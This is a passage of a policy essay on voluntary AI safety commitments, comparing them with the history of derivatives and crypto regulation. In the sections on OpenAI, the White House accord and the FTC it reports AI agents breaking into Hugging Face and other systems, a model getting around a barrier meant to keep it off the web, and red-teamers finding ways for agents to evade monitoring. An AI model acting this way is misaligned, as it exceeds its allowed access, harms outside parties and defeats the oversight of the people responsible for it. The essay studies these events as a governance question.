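In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and about four others joined later. They included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks from its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

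The Seoul promise was far more demanding than those of 2023, because keeping it could require a company to give up its most valuable product. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. The average company passed 53 percent of the tests. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

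The table shows some of the results.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Give real power to trust and safety teams | 2 |
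| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All of them described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. They scored worst on protecting model weights, which is expensive and which customers can't see. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This fits Marchant's concession that guidelines work less well when following them costs money.

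A failed test meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which did not prove that the company had broken it. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labeling them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

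The study also could not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight only 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, a careful outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, though the average of 53 percent is not a rate of compliance.

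The Seoul promises had mixed results too. Twelve of the roughly 20 signers had published a safety framework by late 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and took about six months to finish it, after saying it would need no more than three. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling's team calculated that a company could reach 52 percent simply by copying the best practices already in use at other AI companies.

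The criteria were much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score 20 percent and still have done what it promised. The scores also measured written plans, which may be better or worse than a company's practice. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on broader criteria the same month and gave none of them more than a C+.

No one was responsible for settling disputes over what the commitments meant. In March 2025, Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The 2023 commitments called for a report on each significant new public release, but Google considered this release experimental. Under a binding rule, a regulator or court could have decided whether an experiment open to the public counts as a release, but under a voluntary commitment Google could decide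 for itself.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise that would be expensive to keep, before either set of government commitments had been tested. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally.

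Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and that no company could put some of the strongest security measures in place without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

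Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would still consider delaying a model, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that without a fixed threshold, danger could build gradually with no single moment that caused alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," and its organizers cited the February change. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the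 signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

The critics are right that the old promise failed as a commitment, since Anthropic withdrew it as the conditions that would trigger it came closer. But the policy had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against its use in making biological weapons, although the company was not certain that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. The company could bear the expense of these safeguards without falling behind its competitors.

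Anthropic's reasoning may also be correct, which would count heavily against the substitution premise. A company that can stop only if its competitors also stop needs a rule that applies to all of them. A voluntary agreement would work only if every serious competitor joined and trusted the others to comply, while a statute can bind unwilling companies.

A law that only requires companies to follow their own policies would not have prevented the change. California's SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

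### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. On September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1.

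OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. No legislature could have written such specific rules in a few weeks, and a government official might not have known which training runs to stop. This is good evidence that voluntary action can be quick and well informed.

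The episode is weaker evidence that voluntary action is enough, because the pauses came after the break-in and the company had been slower to act before it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the Times, executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without the proper security checks.

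OpenAI let two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system it used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The company has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. Few companies would invite that kind of scrutiny or allow its results to become public. But OpenAI granted the access voluntarily, and any other developer can still refuse it.

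The two pauses do not refute Anthropic's argument about competition either. A company can stop on its own for 11 days to repair something without falling far behind. The promise Anthropic dropped could have required it to stop for months or years, with no assurance that it would catch up.

### The White House accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House nine days into OpenAI's second pause. President Trump published what appears to be the same document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

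Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control.

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
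3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

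| Deadline | Promise | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must end, and whether the public will see it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the plan may take |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
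| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it does not meet |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, which make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, and provides for outside checks of the company's controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

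It is unclear how much the accord will change. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of its practices, and that these do not always work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had an internal mechanism to keep its model off the web, but the model got around it. An auditor would need to test whether a barrier holds against a model's attempts to get past it, which is harder than confirming that the barrier exists.

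An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and the signers plan to develop standards together at regular meetings. The signers know the technology best, but they would also bear the cost of meeting a strict standard. Deutscher mentions an alternative, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 after consulting AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The consultation included some of the industry's customers, but not the people whose systems a runaway model might attack.

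By the test in *Soft law 2.0*, the accord has strong mechanisms (a team, an auditor and a committee) but weak incentives. A company that hires no auditor will lose some goodwill at the White House and perhaps some customers. Fear of a stricter law is the other usual incentive, but Trump opposes new federal legislation and told the companies to police themselves.

Trump also argued that it would be "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, yet the accord relies on outside auditors to do so. If a private auditor can assess a company's controls, a government inspector with the same training and access could as well. Complexity may justify hiring specialists and paying them properly, but it does not show that inspection has to be voluntary.

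The accord's limited membership is another weakness. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signers in 2026. No developer outside the United States signed it either, although Zhipu, Mistral and others had signed the commitments in Seoul. Companies that did not sign the accord can do less than the signers promised without breaking it.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules about who takes part and what happens when a model fails.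 By contrast, Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report, about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done.

### Turning promises into duties

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

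Congress could turn most of the accord into law with a short statute. It would need to define which developers it covers, give an agency power to approve auditors and see their reports, and penalize developers that fail to hire an auditor or ignore its findings. Congress would not have to predict how AI will develop, because the duties are to monitor, check and repair, and an agency could revise the technical standards. The claim that rules go out of date too quickly is therefore a poor objection to codifying this agreement.

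Federal agencies, which buy a lot of AI, could also write the accord's terms into their contracts. A company that falsely certified its compliance could then face triple damages under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department has used since 2021 against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. This would need no new statute but would reach only companies that want federal business.

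Courts can also give a voluntary standard legal force. Marchant notes in the Carnegie Council article that once an industry has widely adopted a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them. Insurers can add to the pressure by refusing to cover such a company. If all six signers hire auditors and a seventh developer does not, a lawyer for someone harmed by the seventh developer's model would cite the lack of an auditor.

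A court can require more care than is common in an industry. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new safety device. So a company that keeps every promise in the accord could still lose a negligence case if those promises were too weak.

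### California's suit and the federal investigation

Both kinds of general law, the law on harm and the law on false promises, are now being applied to frontier AI companies. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the claim succeeds, OpenAI would be responsible whether or not it had ever signed a commitment.

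The Federal Trade Commission can act on broken promises more directly. It confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models.

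The FTC is using its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A claim is deceptive under that law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. If a company says on its website that it tests every model for dangerous abilities but has skipped the tests, that statement could qualify. A promise to the White House about protecting model weights is a harder case, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

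A practice can also be unfair without any false statement, if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that consumer protection law covers what a company's AI agents do on their own, while criminal hacking laws may not. Those laws usually require intent to break in, and it is unclear whose intent would count when 700 software agents do it. But Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, took a narrow view of unfairness two years earlier. Dissenting from a case against an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because others might misuse a tool with many uses.

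The objection has less force when the company's own agents did the damage, as at Hugging Face. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies, so he is helping six companies carry out voluntary promises while his agency investigates two of the six. His two roles make the outcome harder to predict. The companies might take the promises more seriously, but the agency might also be reluctant to discredit an agreement that the president has praised.

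Even if the FTC clearly won a case, it would probably get an order first rather than a fine, since it generally cannot seek penalties for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Such orders often last 20 years, and each violation can cost a company more than $50,000. An order could require the audits that are voluntary under the accord, but it would be enforceable only against the company that received it.

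Enforcing promises in this way could also discourage companies from making them, as Berman warned about privacy policies in 2000. A precise promise is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a vague one. Wang and colleagues found many of the 2023 commitments too vague to score with confidence, and a lawyer concerned about FTC enforcement would advise a company to keep them vague. A statute that required every developer to make the same specific disclosures would remove the advantage of vagueness.

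As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on the main questions. California still has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen what its agents would do and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped them. The FTC has not announced charges against either company, and may never do so. Courts also have yet to decide whether a pledge to a president counts as a statement to consumers, and whether a company can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were as good as other companies'.

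## Finance and the cost of waiting

Congress could still turn the AI companies' promises into law. According to the waiting premise, it can do so later without unacceptable harm. Finance is a good test of this premise because many of the losses are measurable in money. In the late 1990s, American officials considered binding rules for a fast-growing financial market, decided against them, and wrote that regulation might still become necessary.

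### How a seller can owe more than it has

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a currency, an interest rate or the price of oil. Two parties arrange an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In the most common kind, an interest-rate swap, a company might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 4 percent, the company owes the difference, $1 million a year. Nobody hands over the $100 million, which is called the "notional" amount and greatly overstates how much money is at risk.

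A credit default swap is more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a bond or loan defaults. The buyer doesn't have to own the bond, so any number of people can bet on the same bond. The seller can lose most of the notional amount.

Suppose a firm with $20 million of its own money sells protection on $1 billion of mortgage bonds for 0.2 percent a year. It earns $2 million a year, a 10 percent return, as long as nothing goes wrong. The contract requires the firm to hand over collateral (cash or safe assets held as security) if the bonds lose value.

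| What happens to the bonds | What the firm must find | Compared with its $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their value | Nothing | – |
| Their price falls 5 percent | $50 million in collateral | 2.5 times |
| They default and lose 40 percent | $400 million | 20 times |

The firm can therefore go bankrupt before any bond defaults. An ordinary insurer has to hold reserves against claims. In the early 2000s many sellers of credit default swaps did not, and a buyer could not see how much protection a seller had already sold to others.

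### Brooksley Born's questions

American law had long required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the agency exempted many privately negotiated contracts between large or sophisticated parties. Scandals and large losses soon followed, including Procter & Gamble's loss of $157 million on swaps in 1994.

Brooksley Born, who became the agency's chair in 1996, thought the exemption should be reviewed. In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release," which is a set of questions issued before any rule is proposed. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and how much the industry could regulate itself. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind." It left the existing exemptions in force and promised that any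 new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, his deputy Lawrence Summers, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had already pressed her to back down at a meeting in April 1998, according to notes used in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. On the day she announced the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt expressed "grave concerns" in their *Joint Statement* (1998) and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

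Their best argument was about existing contracts. A futures contract made outside an exchange could be illegal and therefore unenforceable. If a court decided that swaps were really futures, anyone who had lost money on one might refuse to pay, which would put trillions of dollars of contracts in doubt. The securities industry's trade association also complained that the agency had simply assumed it had jurisdiction, and argued that swaps did not become futures just because they had similar economic effects (SIA 1998). The legal risk was real, but Congress could have removed it by declaring existing contracts valid while letting the agency regulate new ones.

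Greenspan also doubted that there was a problem to fix. Banking and securities regulators already supervised many of the dealers, and he told Congress that beyond this supervision, "regulation of derivatives transactions that are privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary." Others warned that trading would move to London. Opponents also feared that rules would stifle new products, while Born's agency cited five years of rapid change as a reason to review an old exemption.

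In July the Treasury proposed a law to stop the agency from acting. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, urged senators to consider the proposal very carefully. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with less than $5 billion of capital, nearly defaulted on derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York thought the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, so it arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed a temporary ban on new CFTC rules for these contracts in October, and Born left the agency the following year.

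### The decision to wait

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), published that November, advised Congress to exclude most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforced. All four signers supported the recommendation: Greenspan, Levitt, Summers, who was now Treasury secretary, and Born's successor, William Rainer. As the officials best placed to judge the waiting premise, they endorsed it, conceding that a need for regulation might arise in the future and promising to "continue to monitor" the question.

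Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* says Congress generally followed the Working Group's approach. Congress went further on energy, exempting much electronic trading in oil and gas, although the Working Group had wanted to keep commodities with finite supplies under the old law. Congress did not begin to close that gap until 2008.

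The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to derivatives. Like Section 230, it was a binding rule that freed an industry from other binding rules. It assured companies that courts would enforce their contracts, but left protection against reckless selling largely to the companies' own judgment.

The promise to monitor the market was hard to keep because the Act did not require anyone to report trades to a central register. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, collected totals from large dealers. *OTC derivatives market expands* (Langton, 2005) reported that the BIS published its first figures for credit default swaps in May 2005, more than four years after the Act. The table gives BIS estimates of notional amounts.

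| Date | All OTC derivatives | Credit default swaps |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1998 | $80 trillion | No figure |
| End of 2000 | $95 trillion | No figure |
| End of 2004 | $248 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| June 2008 | $673 trillion | $57 trillion |
| June 2018 | $595 trillion | $8 trillion |

Most of this was in interest-rate contracts, where the notional amount is a poor measure of possible losses. The totals also could not show which firms had sold protection or whether they could pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that Lehman Brothers had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts and that the New York Fed was still asking about the exposures from them a month before the bank failed.

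### AIG

A small London unit of American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance company by assets, sold credit default swaps on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities. AIG did not set aside money to cover the swaps or hedge the risk, because it believed it would never have to pay. Many buyers did not require collateral at first because AIG had an excellent credit rating, but their contracts let them demand it if the rating or the value of the securities fell.

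When house prices dropped, both fell. In September 2008 the US government lent AIG the money to meet its buyers' demands in return for a stake of about 80 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). The government eventually committed more than $180 billion because officials feared that AIG's losses would spread from firm to firm.

It is unclear whether a regulator could have stopped AIG earlier. The Commission found that the 2000 deregulation barred state insurance regulators from overseeing these swaps, although they resembled insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011). AIG had also picked a weak federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. But AIG lost billions more when its insurance companies lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage bonds. State regulators supervised those insurers and did not prevent the losses.

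By the end of 2012 the government had recovered everything it had put into AIG and about $23 billion more. The $180 billion therefore measures how much public money was at risk. The episode did its lasting damage by contributing to the panic and the recession.

### How much the derivatives mattered

The Commission split 6–4 along party lines. The majority concluded that OTC derivatives "contributed significantly" to the crisis and that the 2000 Act was "a key turning point." In its account, credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities seem safe, so investors bought more of them. Banks also used the swaps to build "synthetic" securities, which were bets on mortgages that multiplied the losses without financing any houses. When the crash came, nobody knew which firms owed money to whom, so lenders pulled back from all of them.

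Born (2011) defends these findings in *Deregulation*. She is an interested party, since she sat on the Commission and had lost the argument in 1998.

In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), three Republican commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, reply that derivatives other than credit derivatives played no meaningful part in the crisis. They blame the people who misused financial instruments rather than the instruments. They also point out that several European countries, many with stricter rules than the United States, had housing bubbles and bank failures too. But they accept that ineffective regulation was partly to blame for AIG's failure.

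Wallison (2011), the fourth dissenter, goes further in *Dissenting Statement* and attributes the crisis to government housing policy, which he says led to 27 million risky mortgages. He calls AIG an "outlier" and notes that the Commission found no sign that Lehman's default on its derivatives caused large losses at any other firm.

The dissenters are right that the majority's language is too broad, since most of the contracts in the $673 trillion total did no harm. Wallison's point about Lehman is good evidence against a chain of actual losses, but weaker evidence against panic, because lenders can stop lending out of fear of losses that never come. The government also rescued AIG the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, which spared the buyers of AIG's contracts large losses, so nobody found out how far those losses would have spread.

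The waiting premise depends on whether rules in 2000 would have prevented more damage than they cost, not on whether derivatives were the main cause of the crisis. For AIG they probably would have, because a company that had to set aside money for every contract could hardly have sold $79 billion of protection so cheaply. Rules for derivatives would have done less to limit the housing bubble.

A different binding rule might have helped with the bubble. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to restrict abusive mortgages, but the Fed did not adopt strong rules until July 2008. Born quotes the Fed's general counsel, who said the attitude in those years was that the market should police itself "unless there already is an identified problem."

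### The rules that came later

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the AIG rescue. Shortly before, Gensler, who then held Born's old job, had said that the pending law would regulate the OTC market comprehensively for the first time (Gensler, 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

The Act generally requires standard swaps to go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller, takes collateral from both at the start, and collects more every day as prices move. Dealers must report their trades to databases that regulators can inspect, and must exchange collateral on many swaps that do not go through a clearinghouse. If the firm in the earlier example had been required to put up 5 percent in advance, its $20 million would have supported $400 million of protection instead of $1 billion. The daily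 payments would also have exposed its weakness much sooner.

Writing the detailed rules took years. Mandatory clearing began in March 2013, and the last group of firms came under the collateral rules in September 2022, 24 years after Born asked her questions. By mid-2018, dealers were clearing about 76 percent of interest-rate derivatives and 54 percent of credit default swaps, according to Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion*.

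The derivatives market survived the rules. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), published by ISDA, the industry's own association, puts the notional total at $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025. By then, firms had posted $423.5 billion in advance at the major clearinghouses for interest-rate and credit default swaps.

The opponents of 1998 may still have been right about London. The United States would have been acting alone then. In 2009 the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to introduce similar rules, so traders had fewer places to move to. Clearing also concentrates risk in a few clearinghouses, whose failure could be worse than AIG's.

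### Mt. Gox and Japan's custody rules

Crypto assets, such as bitcoin, allow a more direct comparison, because one company failed while its customers were under several different sets of rules.

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy in February 2014. It reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing, most of them its customers', and later found 200,000. No Japanese statute had specifically required a crypto exchange to keep its customers' coins separate from its own. Customers waited more than ten years, until July 2024, to begin receiving bitcoin from the bankruptcy.

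In 2016, Japan's parliament passed a law that, from April 2017, required cryptocurrency exchanges to register, keep customers' assets separate and submit to audits. In January 2018, hackers stole about $530 million in coins from Coincheck, which was operating while its application to register was pending. Parliament then tightened the rules. Since May 2020, exchanges have had to place customers' cash in trust and keep at least 95 percent of customers' coins offline, where hackers cannot easily reach them. They must match the remaining coins with assets of their own.

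Japan had also waited. It wrote its first custody rules only after one disaster and strengthened them only after another, but they were in place when FTX failed.

### What FTX customers recovered

FTX, a group of crypto exchanges run from the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing because FTX had let an affiliated trading firm, Alameda Research, spend it. What customers recovered depended on which part of the group they had used.

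| Part of the group | Custody rules | When customers got their assets | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Japan's rules on separate assets and offline storage | From February 2023 | Everything, in the original coins or cash |
| LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange | CFTC rules on separate assets | It never stopped operating | No losses |
| FTX's international exchange | A 2020 Bahamian law | From February 2025 | About 119 percent of small claims; 78 percent of larger ones by September 2025 |
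| FTX US | State licenses, with no federal custody rule for crypto exchanges | From February 2025 | About 119 percent of small claims; 95 percent of larger ones by September 2025 |

The percentages in the last two rows are misleading, because the bankruptcy court valued the claims at the prices of November 2022, when crypto was cheap. It set a bitcoin at $16,871. Someone who had held one bitcoin on the international exchange would have received about

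1.19 × $16,871 ≈ $20,100

in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. That would buy roughly a fifth of a coin. A customer in Japan could have withdrawn the whole coin two years earlier.

Customers outside Japan also depended on luck. For example, the people running the bankruptcy sold FTX's early stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. If FTX's investments had done badly, these customers would have recovered much less, while the Japanese customers' coins would still have been there.

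The statute was only part of the reason for Japan's result. FTX had bought an existing Japanese exchange that already followed the local rules, and on November 10, the day before the group filed for bankruptcy, Japan's regulator ordered the subsidiary to keep its assets in the country. The Bahamas also had a law, but it did not stop FTX from misusing its customers' money. LedgerX is perhaps the better comparison, since it had the same owner as FTX US and operated in the same country. Federal custody rules covered LedgerX's customers, and they lost nothing.

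The Japanese rules have limits. In May 2024 thieves took about $300 million in bitcoin from another Japanese exchange, DMM Bitcoin, which replaced its customers' coins with help from its parent group and later closed. Soon after FTX failed, two large American exchanges, Coinbase and Kraken, announced that they were leaving Japan. Both blamed market conditions, but the cost of complying may have made the decision easier.

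### Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed MiCA, the EU's law on crypto assets, in September 2020, and legislators adopted it in May 2023. It requires exchanges to get a license and keep customers' assets separate, and it makes them liable for many losses from hacking. It also covers stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their issuers must hold reserves and redeem the most common kind at face value. The stablecoin rules began to apply in June 2024 and the rest that December, though countries could give existing exchanges until July 2026 to comply.

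In the United States, federal agencies relied on laws written long before bitcoin. The SEC spent years in court arguing over which tokens counted as securities. States issued licenses, and New York had its own detailed rules from 2015. Despite this patchwork of rules, Americans still bought TerraUSD, a stablecoin without adequate dollar reserves. TerraUSD and a sister token collapsed in May 2022, again before MiCA took effect, wiping out about $40 billion in market value.

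Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, by which time people held about $250 billion in stablecoins worldwide. The Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of cash or other safe, short-term assets for every dollar of stablecoins, and to publish what they hold every month. If an issuer fails, holders of its coins have priority over other creditors. The Act applies from January 2027 at the latest, more than two years after Europe's stablecoin rules took effect.

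Europe's earlier start has drawbacks too. The issuer of Tether, the largest stablecoin, did not seek approval under MiCA, so European exchanges stopped offering the coin to their customers. A license from one country lets an exchange serve the whole EU, so customers across the EU depend on the least careful regulator. In 2025 an EU review found that Malta should have examined one applicant more thoroughly before approving it. The European rules are too new for anyone to know how well customers would do if a large exchange failed.

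The GENIUS Act does not cover exchanges that spend their customers' assets, the problem that ruined those of FTX. The Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would deal with it. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* summarizes the bill as dividing authority over crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with rules against fraud and a requirement to keep customers' assets separate. In mid-September 2026, nearly four years after FTX failed, the bill was only approaching a procedural vote in the Senate. PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) reports that the remaining disputes centered on crypto companies' involvement with banks.

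The crypto industry is much richer than it was when Mt. Gox failed, and its political groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The industry has asked for a federal law for years, so it has not used its influence only to block one. But if legislators wait, an industry they could once have regulated over its objections may gain a large say in how the law is written.

### Regulatory sandboxes

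A regulatory sandbox can make early rules more flexible by letting a company test a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. A company that needs a license can get a restricted license for the test. The test usually lasts a few months and involves a limited number of customers, and the company must have a plan to protect them if the product fails. The regulator can relax some of its own rules but cannot waive a statute, so the sandbox operates within binding law.

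The authority accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first two rounds, and 41 of those ran tests. It reported that about 90 percent of the companies that finished tests in the first round continued toward a wider launch. This is weak evidence that the sandbox helped them, because the authority had chosen promising applicants.

Economist Giulio Cornelli and his colleagues provide better evidence. They compared companies that entered the British sandbox with similar ones that entered later or not at all. Those in the sandbox raised about 15 percent more money over the following two years. Investors apparently valued the regulator's attention, or at least the reduced legal uncertainty. The study does not show whether customers were safer, and some of the money might otherwise have gone to the companies' competitors.

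A sandbox can also be too small to be useful. In March 2023 the EU opened a pilot program for trading securities on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind bitcoin. After two years regulators had approved only three operators, and companies complained about its size limits.

Small tests are best at finding faults that affect each customer separately, such as a confusing contract or a misdirected payment, and poor at finding dangers that come with size. AIG's swaps would probably have passed a trial with a dozen buyers in 2003, since house prices were rising and buyers were paying their premiums on time. The danger was that one company sold a large number of contracts that could all go wrong at the same time.

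### When delay becomes hard to reverse

Waiting does the most harm when a market grows quickly. The market for credit default swaps grew about ninefold between the end of 2004 and June 2008, doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, a legislature that began work at the end of 2004 and took two years would have faced a market about three and a half times as large by the time it finished.

Its law would probably have covered only new contracts, because changing the terms of old ones is unfair and may be unlawful. In 1998, Born had promised the same limit for any new restrictions. AIG had stopped selling protection on most risky mortgages by mid-2006, so even a law passed within two years would not have covered most of the contracts that brought the company down.

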